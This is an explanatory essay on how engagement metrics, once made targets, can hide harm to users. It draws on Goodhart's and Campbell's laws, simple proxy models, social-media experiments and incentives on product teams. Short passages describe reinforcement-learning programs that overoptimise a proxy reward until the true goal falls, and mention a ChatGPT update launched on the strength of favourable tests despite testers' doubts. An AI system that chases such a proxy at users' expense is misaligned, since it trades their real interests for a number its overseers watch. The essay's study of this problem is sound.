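# How engagement metrics, once they become a product's main goal, hide harm to its users

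## Engagement metrics as evidence and as goals

Engagement metrics measure how people use a product, such as how many open it, how often they return, how long they stay and what they click. Companies that run apps, websites, games and chatbots collect them automatically, because every visit leaves a record on the company's servers. The metrics help a company find out whether people want its product. Many companies also turn them into targets, and pay and promote staff for raising them. These targets can hide harm, because people can use a product more without getting more out of it, and a team that watches only the metric may not notice when the extra use harms them.

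### The basic measurements

Suppose a small company makes an app in which secondary-school students do their homework. The app is imaginary, and so are its figures.

If 3,000 different students open an app on a Tuesday, it has 3,000 daily active users that day. If 10,000 students open it at least once that week, it has 10,000 weekly active users. A student who opens the app forty times on Tuesday counts once, as does a student who opens it by accident.

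Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 students sign up in the first week of September and 400 of them use the app four weeks later, four-week retention is 40 percent. Time spent is how long people use the product, such as 12 minutes a day for the average active student. It is the hardest of these metrics to interpret, because a rise to 15 minutes could mean that students are doing more exercises or that they are stuck.

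An A/B test is an experiment on live users. To find out whether a shorter sign-up form would help, the company shows it to a random half of new students and the old form to the other half, then compares how many in each group finish. Since chance alone decides who sees which form, a large difference between big groups almost certainly comes from the form.

A guardrail metric is a second number that must not worsen while the team raises its main one. If the short form brings in more students but crashes on older phones, the crash rate can stop the launch. Balfour, Clowes and Winters, who have run growth teams at HubSpot, Atlassian and Pinterest, call nearly the same thing a "tradeoff metric" in *Don't Let Your North Star Metric Deceive You*. Their example is a LinkedIn team that wants more advertising revenue per user. The team can get it by putting more ads in the feed, but it should also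 watch retention, because annoyed users leave. This guardrail protects LinkedIn's future traffic, but it protects users only if those who are badly served actually leave.

### Why companies pick one number

A north-star metric is the single number a company or product team treats as its main measure of success. It might be daily active users for the workplace chat program Slack, or hours of listening for a music service.

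Companies usually adopt a main metric to coordinate their teams. A company with forty product teams cannot argue out every change from first principles, and a shared metric lets the teams settle most disputes themselves. Engagement can also be measured quickly. Server logs can settle an A/B test in days or weeks, whereas finding out whether students learned more algebra takes a school year and exam results that the app company does not hold. A rising metric also gives a young company with no profits something to show investors, and Balfour and colleagues quote the sort of advice that founders hear, "Grow 7% week over week." A company's main metric can change when its investors do. OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly told staff in December 2026 to put short-term revenue ahead of expanding its user base (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth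 Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

Daniel Kyne argues in OpinionX's *North Star Seduction* that companies so often choose engagement as their north star because it is the easiest thing to measure. A north star should be "one number that stands in for customer value", but the popular analytics tools came out of businesses that depend on attention. The founders of Amplitude, Mixpanel and Heap had all worked in social media, and Google Analytics belongs to the world's largest seller of advertising. Kyne has an interest in this conclusion because he founded OpinionX, which sells survey software. Even so, he is right that engagement is cheaper to measure, since server logs already record clicks, while asking people what they needed takes time and money.

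A respectable argument for engagement metrics is that people tend to go back to things that help them. Google reasoned this way about YouTube in 2012, writing that if viewers watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes that sentence as a typical case of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Hours watched can diverge from happiness for purely statistical reasons, even when nobody cheats.

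### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists ran into this difficulty well before software companies did. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted the quantity of money in the economy, which moved with inflation and was easier to control. Statisticians can define that quantity narrowly or broadly, depending on which bank deposits they include, and each country tended to choose the definition that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever definition the central bank had chosen.

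Goodhart had seen this happen at the Bank of England. Research there in 1970 had found a stable relationship between broad money, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering such high interest that some borrowers could deposit the money they had borrowed and perhaps make a profit. Broad money grew far faster than incomes or interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the banks' new freedom to compete. The broad money figure still measured the amount of money, but it was no longer a reliable guide to incomes or interest rates.

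At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first appearance of the phrase "Goodhart's Law". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. But the entry also gives a mechanism, which is that people who face a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. Goodhart adds a point that popular versions rarely include, that the authorities who set the target also want to report success and may therefore hold back when they see somebody manipulating the result.

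The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying schools, police forces and welfare offices. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted 2011), Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to old burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. When an employment office rated its staff by cases handled, they conducted hurried, useless interviews. When it rated them by people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who needed least help. Soviet nail factories made big nails when their target was set by weight and small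 ones when it was set by quantity. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes come from very different institutions and all show the measure distorting the work.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. She was writing about examination results, which distinguish less and less between students as everyone comes to expect a good grade. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had already applied Goodhart's remark well beyond banking.

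Strathern's version is catchier than the original but differs in meaning. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that it cannot be right as it stands. Goodhart advised on New Zealand's central banking law of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. And a vaccination programme that aims to cut smallpox cases does not thereby make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. Pressure breaks a regularity, a link between the thing measured and some other thing that people want. One reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only detected or reported ones, and that an official can cut those by testing less. That is a fair point, but it only narrows the objection. Applied to engagement, the objection means that a company that makes time spent its target still knows quite accurately how much time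 people spend, but can no longer infer from this that they are better off.

The short note *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* distinguishes Goodhart's law, which is about the value of a measure, from Campbell's law, which is about the pressure and corruption that a measure brings. It quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who works on software teams and thinks that people in the technology industry mostly mean Campbell's law when they cite Goodhart's. Hicks has a point, because a product team with a target changes how it works, and Goodhart's law, as a rule about statistical regularities, covers only part of that change.

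### Checking a problem or chasing a number

Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". But when the scores "become the goal of the teaching process", he argued, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

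A product team faces the same choice. It can start with a person who is trying to do something, use numbers to check that its users really have some difficulty, and later use them to check that a change removed it. The team can then learn from the numbers that it was wrong. Or it can make the number itself the goal and look for whatever raises it. Any change that raises the number then counts as a success, and the team never has to ask whose problem it solved.

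The product management coaching post *Users Over Pirate Metrics* says, "The goal of a product company is NOT engagement or retention." According to the post, the goal is to solve a problem for a user. It criticizes the habit of reciting the "pirate metrics" (acquisition, activation, retention, referral and revenue, or AARRR) as if they were goals. They are categories of measurement, and the post says a goal should use "the language of the user, not a Silicon Valley investor". The coach estimates that more than 80 percent of the people who come for help with product cases make this mistake. This is only one coach's impression of their clients, but those clients are preparing for product management jobs.

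Other practitioners criticize relying on a single metric but keep the commercial aim. Balfour and colleagues compare a north star metric to a scoreboard, because it shows how the game is going but doesn't help with the next play. Winters describes how Pinterest's growth team once combined two actions, saving a picture and clicking on one, into a count of "weekly active repinners or clickers". An experiment that reduced saves but increased clicks could still count as a success, which Pinterest's head of product called "false rigor". The combined metric also gave teams no reason to bring in new pictures when old ones reliably drew clicks. The proposed remedy is a set of metrics covering retention, engagement and revenue. This would expose Pinterest's mistake, but it would miss a product that does well on all three and still leaves its users worse off, since none of them records what users wanted.

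Kyne comes closer to that with the case of Medium, a publishing site whose main metric was "Total Time Reading". Its product lead, Pete Davies, wrote in 2013 that "we optimize for the time that people spend reading". Medium put a panel of recommended articles beside every piece, writers competed for places in it, and by 2015 seven of the nine most recommended articles were clickbait lists. Many of the best writers left. Kyne blames the metric for all of this, which is probably too simple, because Medium also began selling advertising in 2015 and that alone could have driven writers off. The contrast with the newsletter company Substack is also less clear than it looks, because Substack had its own main metric, monthly subscription revenue. According to Kyne, Substack differed because it started with writers' most pressing problem, getting paid, and then worked down the list of their other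 problems.

### The homework app under two instructions

The imaginary homework app now has a fault. At one step it asks students to type out their working in an equation editor, and 45 percent of those who reach that step quit.

One way to proceed is to find out why students quit. The team watches a dozen students try the exercise. Most have already done the mathematics on paper but cannot enter a fraction in the editor on a phone. A few do not understand the exercise, and a better editor would not help them. The team lets students photograph their handwritten working instead and runs an A/B test, in which the share who quit falls to 20 percent. Because the students wanted to get their homework done, the team also asks teachers whether students in the two groups handed it in. More of the students who could submit photographs did. Daily use also rises, because students who had given up on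 the app return.

Suppose instead that a manager tells the team to raise daily active users by 10 percent before Christmas. The team adds a streak, which counts the days in a row that a student has opened the app and drops to zero after a missed day, and an alert at nine in the evening for anyone about to lose a streak. Nobody looks at the equation editor. A sound A/B test shows that the alerts cause more students to open the app, but in many of the new visits the student taps one easy question and closes the app in under a minute.

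| | Before | After repairing the step | After streaks and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Four-week retention | 40% | 44% | 44% |
| Students who quit at the editor | 45% | 20% | 45% |
| Homework handed in | 60% | 70% | 60% |

The two projects look identical on a dashboard that shows only the top two rows. The company's logs contain the figures on quitting, but a manager who wants daily users has no reason to ask for them. The information in the last row isn't logged, so someone would have to call a teacher to get it. Adding time spent to the dashboard might not help much, because the average could fall in both cases. Photographing a page is quicker than struggling with an editor, and streaks bring in very short visits.

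Streaks may help when an evening alert reminds a student who meant to work and forgot. If there were enough such students, the figure in the last row would rise. But that student adds the same amount to the daily count as one who picks up the phone at bedtime to keep a streak going.

Two separate things have gone wrong in the company that chased daily use. First, daily use no longer tracks user value, meaning what a person gains from the product by their own considered judgement, after costs such as lost sleep. Opening the app used to be a fair sign that a student was doing homework, but it has been a much weaker one since the alerts began. Second, the builders have stopped learning about their users in other ways. They don't interview users or call teachers, so they no longer see that the editor is driving students away.

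A team that still talks to students when its metric becomes misleading will soon meet one who hates the nine o'clock alert. If the team stops talking to students while the metric is still reliable, it will notice nothing wrong, and it will have no other way to find out when the metric becomes misleading. Campbell advised evaluators to gather the judgements of staff and clients systematically and compare them with the figures. Where the two disagreed, evaluators were to distrust the figures until they understood why. Thomas and Uminsky report a case from England in the 2000s, when hospitals were under heavy pressure to meet targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, staff saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but when researchers surveyed the patients, only 69 percent said they had been seen in that time.

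## Why a rising engagement number can stop tracking what users gain

The streak alerts in the imaginary homework app broke the link between daily use and what students gained. Such a link can break for several reasons, some far more damaging than others. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

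The regressional failure happens whenever a proxy is inexact. If a company keeps the features that score highest on time spent, it will keep some that help people and some that merely take a long time, such as a search page where everyone has to look twice. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this, because selecting for an imperfect measure always selects partly for its errors. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3".

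In extremal failure, a relationship holds over the range where people observed it but breaks down outside it. Among students who use the homework app for ten to forty minutes a night, the ones who use it longer may well learn more, but we can't assume the same pattern holds for a student who uses it for four hours and then sleeps for five. In the basketball example, the extreme case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. It treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly as the pressure increases.

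Causal failure happens when someone raises the number in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose students who open the app every day get better marks, mostly because they are conscientious. An evening alert can get other students to open the app too without making them conscientious. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the original relationship perfectly. Their example is a developer who models wind speeds correctly but builds so many windmills that the wind slows down.

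The adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. If a video site ranks videos by watch time, video makers have a reason to stretch a two-minute answer to eleven minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant place the "cobra effect" in this category, after a story (possibly a legend) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Medium's clickbait writers did something similar, as does a product manager who splits one task into two visits before a performance review.

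*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which fits the Bank of England's experience with commercial banks. A reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the law doesn't seem to have been about regressional failure originally. The second objection has some merit, because regressional failure on its own gives a company no reason to stop pursuing its metric.

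### A noisy proxy only disappoints

Suppose a team has 100 candidate features. Each would change user value by some amount V, which the team can't see. What the team sees is the change in an engagement metric M, which is V plus an error E:

M = V + E

Assume that V and E are independent of each other, and that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero. If the team observes that a feature has M equal to some number m, its best estimate of V is

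E[V | M = m] = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here E[V | M = m] is the expected value of V when the score M equals m, and var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in M that comes from differences in V. If V and E both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, and the team should halve each score to estimate V.

The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. M has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41 and the winning feature's expected score is about 3.55. Its expected value to users is half that, about 1.77. If the team could see V directly, it would choose a feature worth about 2.51 on average.

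The team believes it has delivered twice as much value as it has, and it misses about 0.74 that a better measure would have found. But users still gain much more than they would from a feature picked at random, which would be worth nothing on average. Choosing from more candidates doesn't turn the gain into a loss. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner scores about 5.45 and is worth about 2.72. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also concludes that when only this kind of failure is present, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

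A larger A/B test reduces the disappointment but does not eliminate it. Part of E is chance, which shrinks as more users enter the test. The rest is the gap between using a feature and benefiting from it, which remains however many users take part. A separate measure whose errors are unrelated to the first's would help more. In the homework app, the team could choose a feature by daily use and then estimate its benefit from teachers' records.

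### Cheap minutes that cost users something

For users to end up worse off, there must be some way of raising M that lowers V. The simplest version splits the time people spend into useful minutes, u, and compulsive minutes, c, which people spend although they would rather have stopped. The metric counts both alike. For users, suppose that a compulsive minute does half as much harm as a useful minute does good:

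M = u + c

V = u − 0.5c

Suppose also that one unit of a team's effort buys either 1 useful minute or 3 compulsive ones. It is hard to make a better algebra exercise and easy to make a more insistent alert. A team with ten units of effort then has these choices:

| Effort on useful / compulsive minutes | Change in M | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 6 / 4 | +18 | 0 |
| 0 / 10 | +30 | −15 |

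A team maximizing M will put all its effort into increasing compulsive minutes. M has no noise in this model, so a bigger or better A/B test would only make the company more confident in a harmful decision.

The problem may not show up in past data either. Suppose that across the company's older features, useful and compulsive minutes varied independently, and the standard deviation of useful minutes was twice that of compulsive minutes. Then M and V would have a correlation of about 0.76 across those features. An analyst could reasonably conclude from that history that time spent was a decent proxy, and it was, as long as nobody was trying to produce compulsive minutes in particular.

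The result depends on how much effort it takes to add each kind of minute. If useful minutes took less effort, the same team with the same metric would only help its users. I made up the 3-to-1 ratio and the half-minute of harm, so the model can't show that real products hurt anyone.

 

### When impulse and considered preference differ

A company could chase compulsive use even with the best intentions. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

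In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. As long as the user wants more, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to impulse, in which case the user moves on to the next one without making a decision. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

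A session therefore has a wanted part, in which the user gains v − W per item, and an overrun, in which the user gains nothing from the content and loses W per item. On average the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items and the overrun lasts p/(1 − p), which gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected user value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 1.5 and W = 1, and start with content that has no pull on impulse:

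| Content | q | p | Session length | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session by four items, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. A company that records only session length can't tell them apart. If p rises further, to five sixths, the session reaches 15 items and the user gains nothing. Beyond that point the user stops coming, and engagement drops from 15 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to people who use a platform heavily until the day they delete their account.

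They also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, hold people for longer while giving them less per item, or both. Their example of the second case is a person who wants to pair earphones with a phone and has to watch several poor videos instead of one good one. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available, so the model is not an argument against engagement metrics in general.

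Kleinberg and colleagues make two important assumptions. They count only the considered preference as what the user really wants. They also assume that users correctly predict how much longer than intended they will stay, and that they stop visiting once visits do them more harm than good, so no user can lose out on average. Someone who underestimates the extra time could keep visiting even though the visits harm them overall.

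### Extreme errors and increasing pressure

The arithmetic for the 100 features assumed normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) still assume that error is independent of the true goal, but let it follow a power law, under which most errors are small and a few are enormous. The top-ranked candidates then tend to be those with enormous errors. When candidates can differ only within limits on the true goal, stricter selection on the metric first improves the result and then worsens it, until the winner is no better than a candidate picked at random.

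To show how pursuing a metric can cause harm, rather than just do no better than random, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the independence assumption and let the worst options have the most extreme errors. Pushing the metric up can then make the result worse without limit. Compulsive features could work like this if the ones that serve people worst can also add the most minutes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

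El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have been consuming. The designers choose among 100,000 possible settings using a test that underestimates this drift. Across all the settings, test scores and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score is 56,539, but the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a test can correlate well with true scores across all the options and still lead designers to pick a terrible one.

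In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn which actions earn the most of a numerical reward. They had the programs optimise a proxy reward increasingly hard in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and tracked the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, counting even slight falls, and did not fall in the rest.

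Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. At first the program has plenty of room to improve, and raising the proxy usually also brings it closer to the true goal. Eventually it reaches the limit of what is possible in its world and can only move along the edge, where the direction that raises the proxy may lead away from the goal. By analogy, a product team may face a similar problem once it has made the obvious improvements and users have only so many free hours. The researchers generated their worlds and rewards at random, so their 19.3 percent is not an estimate of how often products go wrong.

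### Do people use products more than they want to?

Every way that compulsive use harms people depends on them spending time they would rather not spend. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran the most direct test of this in 2020. They reported the experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and revisited it in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

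To measure habit, the economists offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit alone is no sign of harm, because people also form habits that are good for them.

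Another random group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, as a measure of self-control. Although using it was optional and unpaid, 89 percent of the group used it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who were using the apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for a tool that limits their use.

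Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 percent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate varied widely, from under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants to over 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The 31 percent is a model-based estimate using data from people who volunteered for a study of phone use early in the pandemic. When the economists reweighted the sample to match the national population, the estimate rose. But they had guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. This kind of mistake, which Kleinberg's model rules out, makes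 it easier for people to keep returning to something that leaves them worse off.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a more recent study of single sessions, compared people's regret after using social media with how long they had stayed and how long they had meant to stay. Regret had a correlation of only 0.20 with session length, but 0.48 with the feeling of having stayed longer than intended. This fits the distinction between the wanted part of a session and the overrun, and suggests that time spent is a weak predictor of regret on its own. YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret and LinkedIn the lowest.

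### What happens when people stop

If time on a platform does people good, taking it away should make them feel worse. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this during the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked Facebook users (2,844, according to the working-paper version) how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts. They then had a random subset deactivate and checked that they had.

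People who deactivated Facebook spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the control group, and the payment they wanted for giving it up again had fallen by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. They had apparently overestimated how much they would miss it.

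A much larger experiment took place before the presidential election of 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Several of the authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. (Meta has also run a deactivation study of its own.)

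People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. Exploratory analysis suggested larger effects among people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram.

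These effects are small and don't support the idea that Facebook makes the ordinary adult miserable. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more use means more benefit, since people wanted money to stop, and stopping made them feel slightly better. Phone records from the 2020 experiment show that people who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram and Facebook with other things people do on their phones, and provides little evidence about what would happen if they put their phones down.

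### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

People may use something they don't value because everyone else does, not only because they lack self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), repeats the main figures.

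The economists asked students what they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. They told them that they might later receive a real offer at a random price, and would get it only if their answers implied that they would accept. This gave the students a reason to answer honestly. The economists also asked about a case in which other participants at the university would receive offers to deactivate too, and about one in which all of them would deactivate together. Current users gave these average answers:

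| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Deactivating while others also receive offers | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part deactivates together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

So the same students who wanted about $50 to leave by themselves would, on average, have paid for everybody to leave at once. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked those users why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of the Instagram users and 40 percent of the TikTok users. The economists also asked about a maps app for comparison, and only 5 percent of respondents would have preferred a world without it.

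The Instagram result is the weaker of the two. Only 46 percent of its users put a negative value on the platform, so the average is negative only because those who disliked it felt more strongly than those who liked it. In the dollar exercise, 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on that platform, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it when the economists asked them directly. Students on one campus may also depend on each other's habits more than most adults do.

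Still, the result shows a kind of harm that a company's usual methods would miss. Retention and ordinary A/B tests both measure whether a person comes back while their friends are still on the platform. The top row of the table covers that situation, and there TikTok appears to be worth $55 a month.

### Does chosen use reveal value?

Many economists would object that people's choices are better evidence than their complaints. Nobody forces adults to open Instagram, and somebody who opens it forty times a day presumably gets something out of it. Some evidence supports this objection. Most participants in the screen-time experiment thought their phones made their lives better, while 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what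 they pay for it. They estimate a much smaller loss from overuse, about $20 billion a year for all social media.

One reply is that setting a limit is also a choice. A person who blocks Instagram on Monday for the rest of the week and tries to open it on Tuesday has made two conflicting choices, but the record of their visits contains only one. A similar difficulty is that people wanted less money to leave Facebook after they had spent a month without it. Bursztyn and colleagues add that when people choose between using a platform and being left out, their choice doesn't show whether they are glad the platform exists.

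A defender of chosen use can answer that people's plans deserve no more weight than what they choose in the moment. Someone who plans to leave a party at ten but happily stays until midnight has lost nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that considered preferences are the real ones, and the screen-time experiment similarly uses limits set in advance as a guide to what people want. Measuring regret afterwards avoids some of this problem, because people can then judge the time they actually spent. The link between regret and staying longer than planned is therefore stronger evidence of a loss than the broken plan alone.

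But much of the disagreement disappears once total use is separated from additional use. The $300 billion is an estimate of what people would lose if a platform vanished. A product team is usually deciding whether to add a feature that will bring in another three minutes a day, and those minutes can be worthless or harmful even if the first twenty were worth a great deal. Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features by asking what people would choose in advance. Some features are so entertaining that people would want to allow themselves more time with them, while others make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds raise time spent, and the economists say researchers still need to work out how to tell them apart.

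## How goals, experiments and promotions steer a product team

A product team usually gets its target from someone higher in the company and builds whatever seems likely to meet it. The team seldom asks people beforehand whether they want to spend another three minutes a day on an app. By the time the company decides whether to launch a feature, it no longer considers most of what it could have learned about the feature's effect on users.

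### From the company's goal to a performance review

Saying that a platform maximises engagement can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The top level is a goal for the whole company or a team, such as daily active users. The second is a team's goal for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group of users who did not get the team's new features. The third level consists of the measurements used to decide whether to launch a single feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest level consists of the weights inside a ranking algorithm, such as the weight given to the estimated chance that a person will click on a post.

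Suppose the imaginary homework app has grown to ten million users, and its executives want 10 percent more daily active users within a year. This goal already leaves out why students open the app.

The executives divide the goal among their teams, and the notifications team has to raise engagement by 2 percent by June. Each team looks after only one part of the product a student uses, so no team has a reason to count all the alerts the student gets. If the teams for notifications, streaks and class chat each add one evening alert, the student gets three.

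The notifications team then ranks its ideas by how much each could raise daily use before June. A repair that would take eight months drops off the list, however badly students need it, and so does any change that would let students finish sooner and leave.

The surviving ideas go into A/B tests. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from industry. Even 10,000 a year is about 27 a day, far too many to interview users about each one. The company's logs record that a student tapped an alert, but not whether she was glad to get it. A short test also over-represents heavy users, because people who don't open the app during the test aren't included.

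At the launch meeting, the team presents a few averages with their margins of error. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies treat such estimates as only one input and also weigh costs and benefits that their metrics miss. But a designer who finds a new alert annoying has no number to set against a measured gain. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update after tests on users went well, although some of its own testers had felt that something was off.

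A performance review reduces half a year's work to a line such as "raised daily users by 2.3 percent". The reviewer can't tell from that line whether the increase came from a better way for students to submit their working or from a streak they didn't want to break. A colleague who talked the team out of a harmful alert has no such result to report, because the alert never launched and so didn't change any metric. Staff see who gets promoted and plan their next half-year's work accordingly.

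### Rewards for the part of a job that an employer can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. In one of their examples, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but can't measure the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

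In the model, the builder earns a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality, and an hour of work is equally tiring on either task. Time spent on care earns nothing extra, so a builder who responds only to pay and effort spends every hour on punctuality. Without the bonus, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, because many enjoy working up to a point. If a house built without care is worth nothing, the best contract has no bonus, even though punctuality can be measured.

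A bonus for raising a metric can make a product manager work more and produce less value. Suppose the value of the manager's week is the hours spent learning what users need multiplied by the hours spent raising the metric. On a fixed salary, the manager works 40 hours, split evenly, and produces 20 × 20 = 400. With the bonus, the manager might work 50 hours but spend all of them on the metric, which produces 0 × 50 = 0.

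Real managers also care about their users and their reputations, so few would go that far. In the general case, Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the milder conclusion that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it for attention. A company that cannot measure whether students are learning should therefore be cautious about tying bonuses to daily use.

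However, the two tasks don't always compete. If spending time with users makes the metric easier to raise, a bonus for the metric encourages that too, and in the model this strengthens the case for the bonus. Many product managers probably see their work this way. Watching students struggle with the equation editor did lead to a repair that raised daily use. But the bonus encourages such work only while it is the easiest way to raise the metric, and adding a streak takes less effort.

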